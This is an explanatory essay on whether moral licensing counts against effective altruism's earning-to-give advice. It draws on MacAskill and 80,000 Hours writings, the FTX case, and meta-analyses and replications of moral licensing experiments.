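# Moral licensing as an argument against earning to give

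## The argument that donating licenses misconduct

Earning to give means choosing a job for its pay in order to donate a large share of the income. Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how money or working time can do the most good, have promoted the idea since the early 2010s. One objection, from social psychology, is that people whose donations make them feel or look like good people may behave worse at work than they would have without donating. Psychologists call the general pattern moral licensing.

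William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who helped to found the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, made the case for earning to give in a 2013 article that encouraged altruistic graduates to work on Wall Street. He estimated typical lifetime earnings at more than $10 million in banking or investment and about $2.5 million in charity work. A banker who gave away half could therefore pay for two charity workers and still live on twice what either of them earned. MacAskill also argued from replaceability: if you refuse a job, someone else will do it, so your effect is only the difference between what you would do and what they would do. Plenty of able people want charity jobs, and the runner-up would do the work nearly as well. The runner-up for the bank job would probably give away very little, since the average American household donates less than 5% of its income. MacAskill thought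 the most important consideration was that charities differ enormously in what they achieve with a dollar. Training a guide dog for one blind person costs about $40,000, while curing someone of trachoma, a disease that destroys sight, costs less than $25. A donor can move money to the best charity each year, far more often than an employee can change jobs.

*Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* quotes MacAskill's complaint that people treated earning to give as the best option when they should have treated it as the baseline.

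This arithmetic assumes that donating changes only where the salary goes. The licensing argument is that donating can also change how the donor earns it.

### Credits and credentials

Moral licensing is behaving worse than one otherwise would because one has done a good deed. Patricia Illingworth, who teaches a course on ethics and philanthropy, writes in The Conversation that people who go out of their way to save water, for example, may later use more electricity. It isn't licensing if they would have used the extra electricity anyway, for instance because the summer was hot.

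Psychologists have two accounts of how donating could license misconduct. On the moral credits account, people feel that good deeds earn them credit, which permits them to do something bad later. A trader who has given away half of a year's pay knows that misleading a client is wrong but feels entitled to do it anyway. On the moral credentials account, good deeds make a later questionable act seem innocent. The same trader gives a client slanted information and doesn't see it as lying, because the trader thinks someone who gives away half their pay is obviously not trying to cheat anyone.

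*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010), a review of the early research, proposes two ways to tell these accounts apart. One is to ask people to judge the questionable act. People relying on credits should judge it as harshly as anyone else does, while people relying on credentials should judge it more kindly. The other is to test whether the licence runs out. Credits can be used up, whereas credentials could cover any number of acts, as long as each can be interpreted as innocent.

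Merritt and colleagues think each account is true of different cases. Credentials work best when the good deed and the doubtful act concern the same thing, such as race, and when the act is ambiguous. Credits from one area of life can license acts in another, even acts that the person admits are wrong. Buying bed nets has little to do with honest bookkeeping, and embezzlement isn't ambiguous, so the argument that donating licenses outright fraud has to rely on credits. Credentials fit more ambiguous conduct, such as overselling a product or putting a risk in the small print. Merritt and colleagues suspect that licensing is especially likely in ambiguous situations, which would make the argument weaker for fraud than for this kind of conduct.

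### Who has made the argument

In June 2013, Kuhn's *Common objections to earning to give* sorted the hostile comments under a Washington Post article about people on this path into five main objections. Commenters said that donors prop up a bad system, that they should be fixing some bigger problem, that charity treats symptoms, that nobody can know how much good a donation does, and that the ends don't justify the means. Kuhn's summary of these early complaints did not include licensing, the worry that giving itself might make donors behave worse.

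The critics who do apply moral licensing to effective altruists wrote after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken up earning to give on MacAskill's advice, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Justin Weinberg gave the idea one sentence in *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, a November 2022 post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. He wrote that some people might worry that the connection to effective altruism had contributed to unwise or unethical moves at FTX through moral licensing.

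The essay on FTX at Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics teaching site at the University of Texas, dates from the trial in the autumn of 2023. Its author discusses overconfidence, self-serving bias and framing, then introduces licensing with the words "one could make the argument". The essay adds the idea of prospective licensing, in which the licence comes from a good deed that is planned but not yet done. On this account, people keep a running moral scoreboard, and merely planning something good can put it into surplus. Bankman-Fried imagined becoming the world's first trillionaire and what he could then do for the world, and that dream might have given him permission in advance. Prospective licensing would matter a good deal for earning to give, because many people who earn to give expect to make their largest gifts late in their careers, long after the first temptations. The author also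 asks whether someone as odd as Bankman-Fried fits the standard concepts of behavioural ethics at all.

Of the three, only *The morality of altruism* (2024), a column in the British monthly The Critic, criticizes the career advice itself. (The columnist is probably Helen Joyce, who wrote the column in the same position in the next issue.) The columnist writes that high earners who give a lot may start to justify infractions because their good works balance them, like dieters who order a low-calorie drink and reward themselves with a burger and fries. This argument, too, is only one sentence long, and the columnist admits to not knowing why Bankman-Fried cut corners.

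So these are brief suggestions. None of the three writers cites a study of donors or estimates how large the effect might be.

Illingworth (2022) gives a fuller version of the argument in *Giving Now*, though it concerns philanthropists in general. She applies licensing to the Sackler family, large donors to the arts who owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Their generosity may have made them feel entitled to put other people at risk. And because the drug does relieve pain, they could easily have told themselves that marketing it hard was a way of doing good, which is essentially the credentials account. Illingworth concludes that charities share in the harm their donors go on to do and ought to vet them for the risk. She calls the Sackler case speculative and says that the general claim is difficult to prove without empirical studies.

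Illingworth wants donors to regard giving as a duty, because people who only do their duty earn no moral credit. This creates a problem for critics of earning to give, since Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, has always presented giving in roughly this way. He compares failing to give to letting a child drown in a shallow pond to save your suit. On Illingworth's reasoning, a donor who really believes this should feel less licence to misbehave than an ordinary philanthropist. It is unclear whether many donors do believe it, especially when they feel pleased with themselves.

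### The argument in premises

None of these writers lays the argout out step by step. A fair reconstruction goes like this:

1. Giving away a large share of one's income, or planning to, raises one's moral standing, in one's own eyes or in other people's.
2. That standing makes misconduct at work likelier than it would be for the same person in the same job without the giving.
3. The added harm is large, or it is of a forbidden kind.
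4. So the effect counts against recommending earning to give.

The main difficulty is showing that donating makes someone behave worse than they would have in the same job without donating. A donor who commits fraud doesn't show this, since plenty of people who give nothing also commit fraud. Evidence that bankers behave worse than charity workers wouldn't show it either, because that might be true even of bankers who never donate. Donating could also make people behave better. Psychologists find moral consistency as well as licensing, meaning that one good deed can make further good conduct more likely. Merritt and colleagues suggest that people tend towards consistency when they see the first deed as a sign of what they are committed to, and towards licensing when they see it as progress already made. Someone who gives away half their salary every year could see their giving either way.

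Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor gives $100,000 a year and that the giving raises the yearly chance of a fraud costing clients $1 million from 1% to 1.5%. The expected extra loss is $5,000 a year, a twentieth of the donations. If the fraud would cost $1 billion instead, the expected extra loss is $5 million a year, fifty times the donations. An argument based on the size of the harm therefore depends mostly on the few people who could do enormous damage.

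Some critics will reject this calculation because they hold that honesty is a side constraint, a rule that limits what anyone may do even for a better outcome, such as not defrauding people. If a donor commits fraud, the good done with the money is no excuse. It is less clear what the rule implies for a student choosing a career. A ban on fraud doesn't obviously forbid a choice that makes one slightly more likely to commit it, since that would also rule out accepting many promotions that slightly raise the same risk.

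The licensing effect also gives a person who would go into banking anyway a reason to stop donating but keep the job. Illingworth comes close to accepting this when she tells charities to turn some donors away, but it sounds perverse as career advice, and the critics of earning to give don't offer it.

### Four claims that resemble it

Writers on earning to give often conflate licensing with other worries about people who earn to give. Those other worries may be sound, but they involve different causes, so evidence for one of them may not be evidence for licensing.

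The oldest related argument is that colleagues corrupt the donor. In a June 2013 New York Times column, reprinted by the Las Vegas Sun, David Brooks warned readers against copying Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old who worked at a high-frequency trading fund and gave much of his salary to fight malaria. Brooks argued that people grow to resemble those they spend time with: "You will become more hedge fund, less malaria." On this account, the donor's attachment to the cause fades because of the job, not the donations. The Critic's columnist makes the same complaint, about the arrogance and greed of highly paid peers, just before turning to licensing. Comparing donors with non-donors at the same firm over several years could separate the two explanations. Corruption by colleagues should make both groups behave worse the longer they stay in the job, while licensing should make donors behave worse than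 non-donors, perhaps most of all just after a gift or a pledge. In 2013 nobody had such data. Adam Shriver, commenting on Kuhn's post, pointed out that Brooks had offered only an intuition, and that there was no more evidence for the hopeful reverse claim that an ethical recruit makes the hedge fund nicer.

A second worry is that a donor might deliberately reason that the end justifies the means, and conclude that a fraud would fund enough good to be worth committing. The essay at Ethics Unwrapped shifts from licensing to this kind of reasoning when it describes Bankman-Fried as licensing himself to do whatever it took to become a trillionaire who could save the world. Someone who thinks that way is following a plan and doesn't need moral credit from past good deeds. Commenters at Daily Nous disagreed about what Bankman-Fried meant when he told a journalist that "the ethics stuff" was mostly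 a front. Eden Lin took him to be disowning only his earlier statement that one shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, while others read the exchange differently. If Lin was right, the exchange hints at calculation but isn't evidence of licensing.

Weighing harms against donations is not sinister in itself. *Show me the harm* (2013), from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, openly gives rough estimates of how harmful finance would have to be to outweigh a donor's gifts. Misconduct that raises no money for charity helps distinguish donors who make this calculation from those who feel their giving entitles them to misbehave. The second kind of donor might bully an assistant or pad an expenses claim, but someone who cheats only for the cause has no reason to do either.

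Moral offsetting is knowingly doing a harm and paying for a good meant to make up for it. It is the hardest of the four to distinguish from licensing because, on the credits account, the licensed donor also knows that the act is wrong and has a balance in mind. But an offsetter gives because of the harm, whereas a licensed donor does harm because of the gift. An offsetter's gifts should therefore grow with the harm and stop if it stops, while a licensed donor would have given the same amount anyway. Offsetting can also lead to licensing. Singer proposed that the Sacklers use their billions to reduce suffering, if possible by as much as they had caused in making the money, and Illingworth objected that making up for the harm this way might leave them feeling entitled to do it again.

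Finally, a good reputation can stop others from looking closely. MacAskill raised this in the week after FTX fell, when he wrote that he would be ashamed if goodwill borrowed from his ideas had "laundered fraud". Illingworth also distinguishes reputation laundering from licensing. A good reputation influences auditors, customers and journalists, so it could protect a fraudster even if donating had no effect on his own conscience. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment that makes this plausible. People who read about an executive's suspect behaviour condemned it less if they had also read about his good deeds, unless the behaviour was a blatant offence in the same area as those deeds, which struck them as hypocrisy. That exception would not cover a financier who gives to malaria charities and steals from depositors, because the donations and the theft are in different areas.

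Anonymous giving offers the cleanest test of whether donating licenses misconduct or only helps to hide it, because a gift that nobody knows about can't make an auditor less suspicious. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which licensing appeared even though the people watching the doubtful act didn't know about the earlier good deed. They add that people may still be imagining what others would think if they knew. Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2025) argue in *Moral Licensing* that concern for image can itself contribute to licensing, with good behaviour in public prompting more selfish behaviour in private. Secrecy alone may therefore not separate the two explanations, and it would also help to know how long the misconduct of donors and non-donors goes undiscovered. If reputation is the whole explanation, donors offend no more often than their colleagues but take longer to catch.

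## How 80,000 Hours and William MacAskill answer

MacAskill and 80,000 Hours have written mostly about whether a well-paid job does harm, and much less about whether donating changes how someone does the job. Their answers are still relevant to licensing, partly because they show how to work out how much misconduct would cancel the good a donor does.

### Replaceability

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argued that it is often better to donate from a well-paid but morally controversial job than from a lower-paid, uncontroversial one. His examples include working for a petrochemical company and speculating on the price of wheat. He didn't extend the argument to careers he called reprehensible, such as being a hit man or a drug dealer.

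MacAskill's main argument is replaceability. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who takes an engineering job at a petrochemical company because it pays more than anything else she could do, and who gives much of the pay away. The company's carbon emissions harm people, but if she had refused the job, another engineer would have done the same work. Emissions would be no lower, and the people her donations help would be worse off. MacAskill thinks that even the people climate change will hurt most would ask her to take the job if they understood this.

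Speculating on wheat is harder to defend this way, because Sophie would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. MacAskill therefore relies on her not intending the harm. If she avoids the most damaging trades, he says, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does at least as much damage as her replacement, he thinks the job can still be right, but only if it pays significantly more and her donations do far more good than her trading does harm.

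The engineering example works only if Sophie does no more harm than the person she replaces. MacAskill thought this likely because she is altruistic and cares about the people whom emissions hurt, so she might even emit less. But if moral licensing makes her feel that her donations entitle her to skip a safety check, she may do more damage than a selfish engineer would have, and replaceability excuses only the damage that would have happened anyway.

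MacAskill considered the objection that a lucrative career might corrupt donors, but he meant that they might pick up selfish values from rich colleagues and stop donating. He suggested that donors announce their plans publicly, so that backing out would embarrass them, or sign a deed that legally binds them to give. Both measures protect the donations but don't address conduct at work. If prospective licensing is real, a public pledge could make conduct worse, since the donor gets credit years before giving most of the money.

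*If you want to do the most good*, a Uehiro Centre post on an Oxford University ethics blog from about 2015, objected that the replaceability argument sets no moral limit on which jobs people may take. A drug dealer can also point out that someone else would sell the drugs, and the Colombian trafficker Pablo Escobar built schools and health centres. MacAskill had said that morally sensitive people were very unlikely to bring themselves to do such jobs, and that doing them would put others off philanthropy. The post answered that most people who cause harm think of themselves as good, and that bankers weren't popular either. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested ruling out jobs that involve inherently immoral acts, such as gross violations of rights, which would exclude hit men and fraudsters but not most traders.

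The Oxford writer also described how donations could mislead donors. Donors can easily count the lives their gifts save, and they feel wholly responsible for them. The harm a bank does is hard to measure, and its employees share the blame. Donors in finance may therefore believe that they do more good than harm when they don't. This isn't quite licensing, because the writer doesn't claim that they behave worse as a result. But someone under this illusion would find it easy to see a doubtful trade as innocent, which is how moral credentials are supposed to work.

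80,000 Hours has since retreated from replaceability. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the argument, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. If an employer's first choice turns down a job, the employer may not find anyone else, or the runner-up may be much worse at the work. A person's true effect might therefore be half of what it appears to be, which in a very harmful job is still a lot of harm. 80,000 Hours added that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. It kept replaceability only as a fairly weak argument for earning to give.

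### The test for harmful jobs

*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which 80,000 Hours first published in 2017 and has since revised, sets out the organisation's view at length. MacAskill is a co-author. The article concludes that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, and gives five reasons. The job may violate people's rights. It may have hidden costs, including damage to the donor's reputation and character. People who think they have found an unusually large benefit have probably overestimated it, and self-delusion makes this worse. Even a convinced consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, might be wrong about morality and needs the cooperation of people who disagree. Finally, there is often a harmless job that is nearly as good. For example, someone who wants to earn a lot in finance can go into venture capital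 instead of selling deceptive products.

Every job does some harm, though, so 80,000 Hours also offers a test that compares a job's benefits with its harms, including the hidden ones. If the harms are larger, the job fails the test. If someone is highly confident that the benefits are at least 100 times larger, the benefits plausibly outweigh the other moral objections. 80,000 Hours bases the figure of 100 on a rough impression of what many people think, and allows anything from 10, for someone close to consequentialism, to 1,000, for someone who puts great weight on rules.

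If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times the harms, any of four further conditions probably rules the job out: you would be harming people as a means to your end, the people who lose out don't consent, one group is exploited, or the arrangement is unjust. A hedge fund that wins money from other frequent traders passes this test, because those traders know the risks and have agreed to play, as in poker. A lender fails it by deceiving a family, hiding that a small rise in interest rates would make their mortgage unaffordable.

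### How much misconduct would cancel the donations

80,000 Hours applies the test to someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and donates $50,000. It measures the good done in units, each equal to the value of giving $1 to a random American. A dollar given to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, counts as 20 units. The recipients are about 100 times poorer than Americans, so 80,000 Hours considers 20 conservative. A dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, counts as four times that, or 80 units. At that rate, the $50,000 does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, and would save about seven lives a year.

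80,000 Hours cites a rough estimate that finance workers cost the American economy about 30% of their salary, and puts this harm at about $70,000 a year. Its own estimate of the harm from jobs that make a financial crisis more likely is $42,000 a year. The article gives the ratio of benefit to harm as over 50. Dividing the $4 million benefit by the two harm estimates gives 57 and 95, both below 100, so the four questions still apply.

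80,000 Hours does not extend this calculation to licensing, but readers can. After subtracting the ordinary harm of the job, the net benefit is about $3.9 million a year. Misconduct caused by the donations would have to do that much extra harm every year to cancel the benefit. Padding expenses or overselling a product would do far less harm than that, but a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe would be enough. If donating raised the yearly chance of a $4 billion loss by about one in 1,000, the expected extra harm would be about $4 million a year, though few people in finance are in a position to lose that much of other people's money.

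The multiplier of 80 changes the result for the donor discussed earlier, who gives $100,000 a year at the cost of an expected $5 million in extra fraud losses. At 80 units to the dollar, the donations are worth $8 million, so they outweigh the losses, at least for anyone who doesn't treat honesty as a side constraint.

The charity estimates come from a 2016 review by GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities. If bed nets now do half as much good per dollar, the misconduct needed to cancel the gain falls to about $1.9 million a year. The harm estimates are also limited because they are averages, which reveal little about the rare disasters on which the licensing argument depends. 80,000 Hours points out that some executives who oversaw poor lending before the 2008 crisis probably did far more harm than typical workers, and perhaps more than they could have made up for by donating their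 income.

### Whether donors would keep the rules

80,000 Hours rules out committing fraud or stealing money while earning to give, but the ratio of good to harm alone wouldn't rule them out for everyone. By the article's figures, a dollar stolen from a random American and given to the Against Malaria Foundation does 80 times as much good as harm. Someone who accepts doing harm when the good is at least 10 times as great would have to remember the hidden harms and doubt the estimate to reject the theft.

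Banning fraud doesn't answer the licensing argument, which is about whether donors will obey the ban. 80,000 Hours comes close to the subject when it warns that people who break ethical norms in small ways, or who spend all day with unethical colleagues, will probably become less likely to act morally. But the article never mentions moral licensing, and its warning describes one bad act leading to another, whereas licensing starts with a good act. Avoiding harmful industries wouldn't remove the problem either, since a donor in a respectable job would have just as much moral credit to excuse bad behavior.

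One reply is that firm rules leave less room for excuses. Someone who weighs each case can always find a reason to make an exception, which a rule against ever touching clients' money doesn't allow. This seems right about moral credentials, which work best on ambiguous acts, but a lot depends on the wording of the rule. 80,000 Hours tells people to avoid anything that seems very wrong from a common-sense perspective, but a donor with strong moral credentials may not notice that an act is wrong. A rule that names the forbidden act would work better. Neither kind of rule does much about moral credits, because someone using them already knows that the act is wrong.

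In November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and that anyone who thinks they are the exception is duping themselves. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) argued that even a utilitarian has strong practical reasons to act with integrity. He added that utilitarianism is only one plausible view among many, so anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also respect common-sense prohibitions. He thinks this leads to something like pursuing good consequences within side constraints. He admitted that he had treated the point as an afterthought when he presented effective altruism, and said he would emphasize it more in future.

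These are reasons not to commit fraud, but they don't make a donor more likely to act on them. MacAskill's remarks about trust are more useful. He warned against the halo effect, the assumption that someone who is good in one way, such as being dedicated to helping others, must be good in other ways, such as being honest. He wrote that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume effective altruists are about as likely to commit crimes as comparable people. In 2013 he had expected Sophie's altruism to carry over into her engineering. But he doesn't make the licensing claim that doing good makes people more likely to behave badly afterward.

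MacAskill also concluded that having "good people" in charge of a company isn't enough. He thought that pooling opinions about Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but that knowing FTX had no functional board, risk department or chief financial officer would have helped much more. Outside checks like these seem to be the best answer to licensing that either he or 80,000 Hours has given. An auditor who reconciles the accounts can find missing money whether the thief felt entitled to it or was just greedy. MacAskill advised individuals to follow common-sense rules more strictly than other people do, like driving at 30 mph in a 30 zone where almost everyone does 35. A commenter, Jonas V, replied that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60, and that effective altruists needed to get better at stopping each other.

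On its current advice page, *Earning to give*, 80,000 Hours recommends the path only in jobs that are neutral or good for society. It worries that donors will lose interest and keep the money, and still suggests a public pledge as one remedy. It worries more that power corrupts, because someone with a fortune may be tempted to act unethically to protect it. 80,000 Hours says this is not a big deal for people in regular jobs such as accounting or medicine, but it is unsure how much to recommend trying to become extremely rich. It advises people who pursue such wealth to find advisers strong-willed enough to challenge them and to set up formal corporate governance. (The page still describes Bankman-Fried as charged with fraud, although he has since been convicted.) The temptation comes from the fortune rather than the giving, but the advice is aimed at the same few people who matter most to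 the licensing argument.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, published a book of career advice under the organisation's name in 2026. That May, on the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), he applied the ideas of replaceability and earning to give to Jeff Bezos. If Bezos hadn't built Amazon, Todd said, someone else would eventually have built something like it, and Bezos could do far more good by using his money effectively. This reasoning treats making the money and giving it away as separate matters, whereas under the licensing argument they are connected.

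### Offsetting and ethical shopping

Someone might accept that donors will sometimes misbehave but argue that their gifts make up for it. *Can we offset immorality?* (2016), by the philosopher Amanda Askell, illustrates this moral offsetting with a steak. Suppose that eating the steak causes 10 units of expected harm to cattle, and that donating $50 creates 50 units of wellbeing. Doing both leaves the world better off than doing neither. If it is permissible to do neither, it seems permissible to do both, at least for someone who judges acts by the harm they do. But the animals that benefit are probably not the ones that suffer, so the diner is forcing some animals to suffer for the benefit of others.

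MacAskill accepts some offsets and rejects others. Allis (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Ethical Consumerism*, summarises his view from chapter 8 of *Doing Good Better* (2015). Paying to offset adultery can't undo the hurt it caused, whereas someone who cancels out their own carbon emissions is like a person who never committed adultery. According to Schwarz, in *Effective Altruism and Ethical Consumerism*, MacAskill also says that it would be wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and donate to animal charities, even if animals suffered less overall. Stealing from clients and giving the money to malaria charities is much more like the meat case than the carbon case, since one group loses and another gains. MacAskill's view therefore ruled out offsetting as a defence of fraud seven years before FTX collapsed.

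Offsetting can still be tempting. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex describes an environmentalist who calculates that about $70 would clean up more carbon than a flight to Europe releases, and who can then take the flight without guilt. A donor who knows roughly what it costs to save a life could similarly calculate how much to give to offset misleading a client.

MacAskill himself uses moral licensing as an argument against ethical shopping in *Doing Good Better*. Allis reports that MacAskill cites experiments in which people who chose a green product then cheated more in a test. MacAskill argues that encouraging people to buy Fairtrade goods might do net harm if they then give less time or money to something more effective. He adds that the effect may not matter much when people treat a small act as the first step towards a larger commitment.

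Allis replies that a small donation to GiveDirectly could also license bad behaviour, as could belonging to a church or an effective altruism group. If buying a bag of coffee can have this effect, it is difficult to see why a donation couldn't. MacAskill could say that the stakes are different. He cites research suggesting that only about a tenth of the extra money shoppers pay for Fairtrade reaches poor producers, while 90% of a gift to GiveDirectly reaches the poor. A slight licensing effect might therefore cancel the benefit of the coffee but not that of the donation. He could also say that earning to give is more likely to produce moral consistency because it is a large commitment. An experiment in which shoppers pick a green product can't test that prediction, because it concerns people who give away a large part of their income for years.

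## What experiments show about good deeds followed by bad ones

Psychologists test for moral licensing by having some people do, remember or imagine a good deed while a comparison group does something neutral. They then give both groups an opportunity to behave well or badly. They assign people to the groups at random, so they can compare how similar people behave with and without the good deed. The argument against earning to give depends on this comparison. However, most participants are students or online volunteers, and probably few of them were giving away half their pay.

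### A well-known experiment and three failed replications

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, told participants they were in a handwriting study. Each person received nine words, which were either positive traits such as "fair" and "generous", negative traits such as "greedy" and "selfish", or neutral words such as "book" and "keys". They copied each word four times, thought about it for a few seconds, and then wrote a short story about themselves using all nine. After some filler questions, the experimenters asked whether they would like to pledge a small donation to a good cause. People who had written about their positive traits pledged a fifth as much as those who had written about their negative ones.

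That comparison exaggerates licensing, because people who have just described themselves as greedy may give extra to make up for it, which psychologists call moral cleansing. A fairer comparison, with the neutral group, gives an effect size (*d*) of 0.62, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. In another of the experiments, participants imagined running a factory and said how much of the time they would operate its expensive pollution filters. The same comparison there gave an effect size of 0.59. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, so the true effect could have been anything from slightly below zero to very large.

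Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated the donation experiment with 105 Dutch students and the factory experiment with 150. Each sample gave a 95% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original, but neither showed licensing. A third attempt used both measures with 940 Americans online. People who wrote about negative traits pledged more than the others, but people who wrote about positive traits pledged about as much as the neutral group. When Blanken and colleagues combined the two original experiments with their three replications, *d* fell to 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero.

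About half the participants in the replications didn't follow the instructions and instead wrote about someone else or said they lacked the trait. Those who did write about their own good traits showed no licensing effect either. Even if the original result had replicated, it wouldn't closely match the claim about donors, since writing a flattering story requires no sacrifice and pledging less to charity isn't misconduct.

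### Pooling the studies

A single failed experiment is weak evidence when there are dozens of others. In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.31. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which is a sign of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. This bias inflates the average.

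Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this bias in a slightly larger collection of studies. One of their methods uses the imprecision of small studies. If journals reject small studies with unimpressive results, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. The method fits a line through this pattern and extends it to a study with no imprecision, which gave a *d* of -0.05, or no licensing. The other method estimates how likely a non-significant result is to be published and adjusts for the missing ones, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the lower figure may be too low and the higher one too high. Many laboratories together repeated an early experiment on prejudice and hiring with 3,134 participants and found a *d* of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

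Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, also criticized the earlier reviews for including only experiments whose authors predicted licensing, which left out much of the research on moral consistency. They collected 217 effects from 31,242 people, whatever the original researchers had expected. Good deeds reliably led to licensing only when the experimenters measured something bad that people might do next, such as cheating, rather than something good that they might fail to do. The effect there was *g* = 0.25 (*g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size). Consistency appeared reliably only in "foot-in-the-door" studies, which ask people for a small favour and then a larger one. For example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. These results are better for the critics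 of earning to give than the failed replications are, because the critics worry that donors will do something bad, not that they will give less.

### Whether anyone is watching

The most recent of these reviews suggests that licensing depends on being watched. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the experiments by how closely participants were observed. Participants counted as explicitly observed if someone saw their decisions directly or if they knew someone would see their responses, as when they answered the experimenter in person. They counted as under "some" observation if they shared a laboratory or classroom with others who weren't looking at their answers, and as unobserved if they were alone or took part online.

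After correcting for publication bias, Rotella and colleagues estimated the licensing effect at 0.51 for people who were explicitly observed, about zero for the middle category, and -0.01 for people who were not observed. Their explanation is that someone who has made a good impression can behave slightly less well afterwards without losing it.

The figure of 0.51 rests on only 11 effects and 546 people, and plausible values range from 0.00 to 0.79. No one randomly chose the experiments in which participants would be watched, so those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, observation predicted the size of the effect even after Rotella and colleagues controlled for publication status and whether the experiment took place online.

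Their account could also explain why so many replications fail, since researchers now run many experiments online. It fits the 2014 replications, in which the Dutch students filled in paper questionnaires at separate desks or in cubicles, and *Moral Licensing: An Empirical Audit and Review*, which Kristin Donnelly presented in 2024. For that review, doctoral students on a course at Berkeley drew licensing experiments at random from the literature and re-ran them online with two and a half times the original number of participants. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing and 4% consistency. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% consistency and 72% neither.

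So only two licensing findings replicated, one of them marginally. The clearer one concerned dishonest reporting of income, apparently by people who had earned it on a platform with a social purpose. It is the closest in the audit to earning to give. But 25 tests at the usual threshold will produce about one significant result by chance. Every replication was also online, so Donnelly and colleagues can't tell whether licensing is mostly a false positive or depends on having an audience.

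### What an effect of this size would mean

To illustrate these effect sizes, suppose that 10% of people in some job would misbehave without having done a good deed, that people's tendency to misbehave follows a normal distribution, and that a good deed shifts everyone's tendency by the same amount. A *d* of 0.18 would raise the share who misbehave to about 13.5%, 0.31 would raise it to about 16.6%, and 0.51 to about 22%. With the estimate for unobserved people, the share would stay at about 10%. The estimate for observed people is so uncertain that the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 31%.

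On the same assumptions, an effect of about 0.16 would raise the invented donor's yearly chance of committing fraud from 1% to 1.5%. That effect is close to Kuper and Bott's higher estimate, so the example wasn't absurd. The weak point is the assumption that everyone shifts equally. An average from students who cheat a little more is almost no evidence about the rare person who is close to committing a serious fraud.

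### How well the experiments match earning to give

The cost of the donations seems to weaken the critics' argument. Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) argued in *Paying to Be Nice* that people see a costly good deed as evidence of who they are and then try to live up to it. They infer little from a costless one, so they may feel free to behave less well afterwards. A laboratory experiment and a large field experiment both supported this. In the laboratory, people randomly assigned to make a costly donation behaved more honestly afterwards. Giving away half a salary is very costly, though it may not feel that way to a banker who still lives very comfortably. The evidence is also only two experiments, and any distrust of small studies of licensing should apply equally to small studies of consistency.

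Earning to give also involves donating year after year, and theories conflict about how this affects licensing. Sachdeva told National Geographic, in *Our moral thermostat*, that as selfless acts become routine, they feel like less of a sacrifice and are less likely to license bad behaviour. She added that people who set themselves high standards are less likely to feel they have done enough. Her reasoning about habit implies that good deeds license less when they involve little sacrifice, whereas Gneezy and colleagues think they license more. A donor who hardly notices a standing order to a malaria charity would therefore be safe from licensing if Sachdeva is right, but might be at risk if Gneezy and colleagues are. Donnelly and colleagues also cite an experiment that supports Merritt's distinction between progress and commitment. By that distinction, licensing should be less likely among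 donors who have committed to giving for life, but Donnelly and colleagues say that the conditions for each pattern are not well understood.

Most experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show how a decade of giving affects people. *The Price of Conscience*, a study presented in August 2026 that follows charitable donors over time, makes the same criticism of the existing evidence in its abstract.

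The way effective altruists think may strengthen the critics' argument. Cornelissen, Bashshur and colleagues (2013), in *Rules or Consequences?*, found that people thinking in terms of outcomes tended to balance good deeds against bad ones, while people thinking in terms of rules tended to stay consistent. Donors who chose their career by comparing outcomes seem more like the first group. If the finding is right, MacAskill's advice to respect side constraints, which forbids fraud, could also make licensing less likely by encouraging donors to think in terms of rules.

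Some of the critics' best evidence comes from studies of planned giving. In *Prospective moral licensing* (2015), Cascio and Plant reported four studies in which people who expected to do something good later, such as giving blood or helping with a fundraiser, showed more racial bias in the meantime. Pacific Standard described one of these studies, which involved 94 students, in *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today*. The researchers asked some students whether they would be willing to give blood in the next few weeks. The 25 who said yes then agreed more strongly with openly racist statements than 29 students who had answered an unrelated question and 27 who had answered none. Cascio and Plant saw this as evidence for moral credits, because the statements were too blatant to look innocent.

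Those three groups add up to 81, and the missing 13 students were presumably the ones who refused to give blood. If so, the comparison wasn't properly random, because the other two groups still included people who would have refused. People who refuse might, if anything, be more prejudiced, and leaving them out would then have hidden some of the effect rather than created it. But nobody knows whether they are more prejudiced, and the groups were small.

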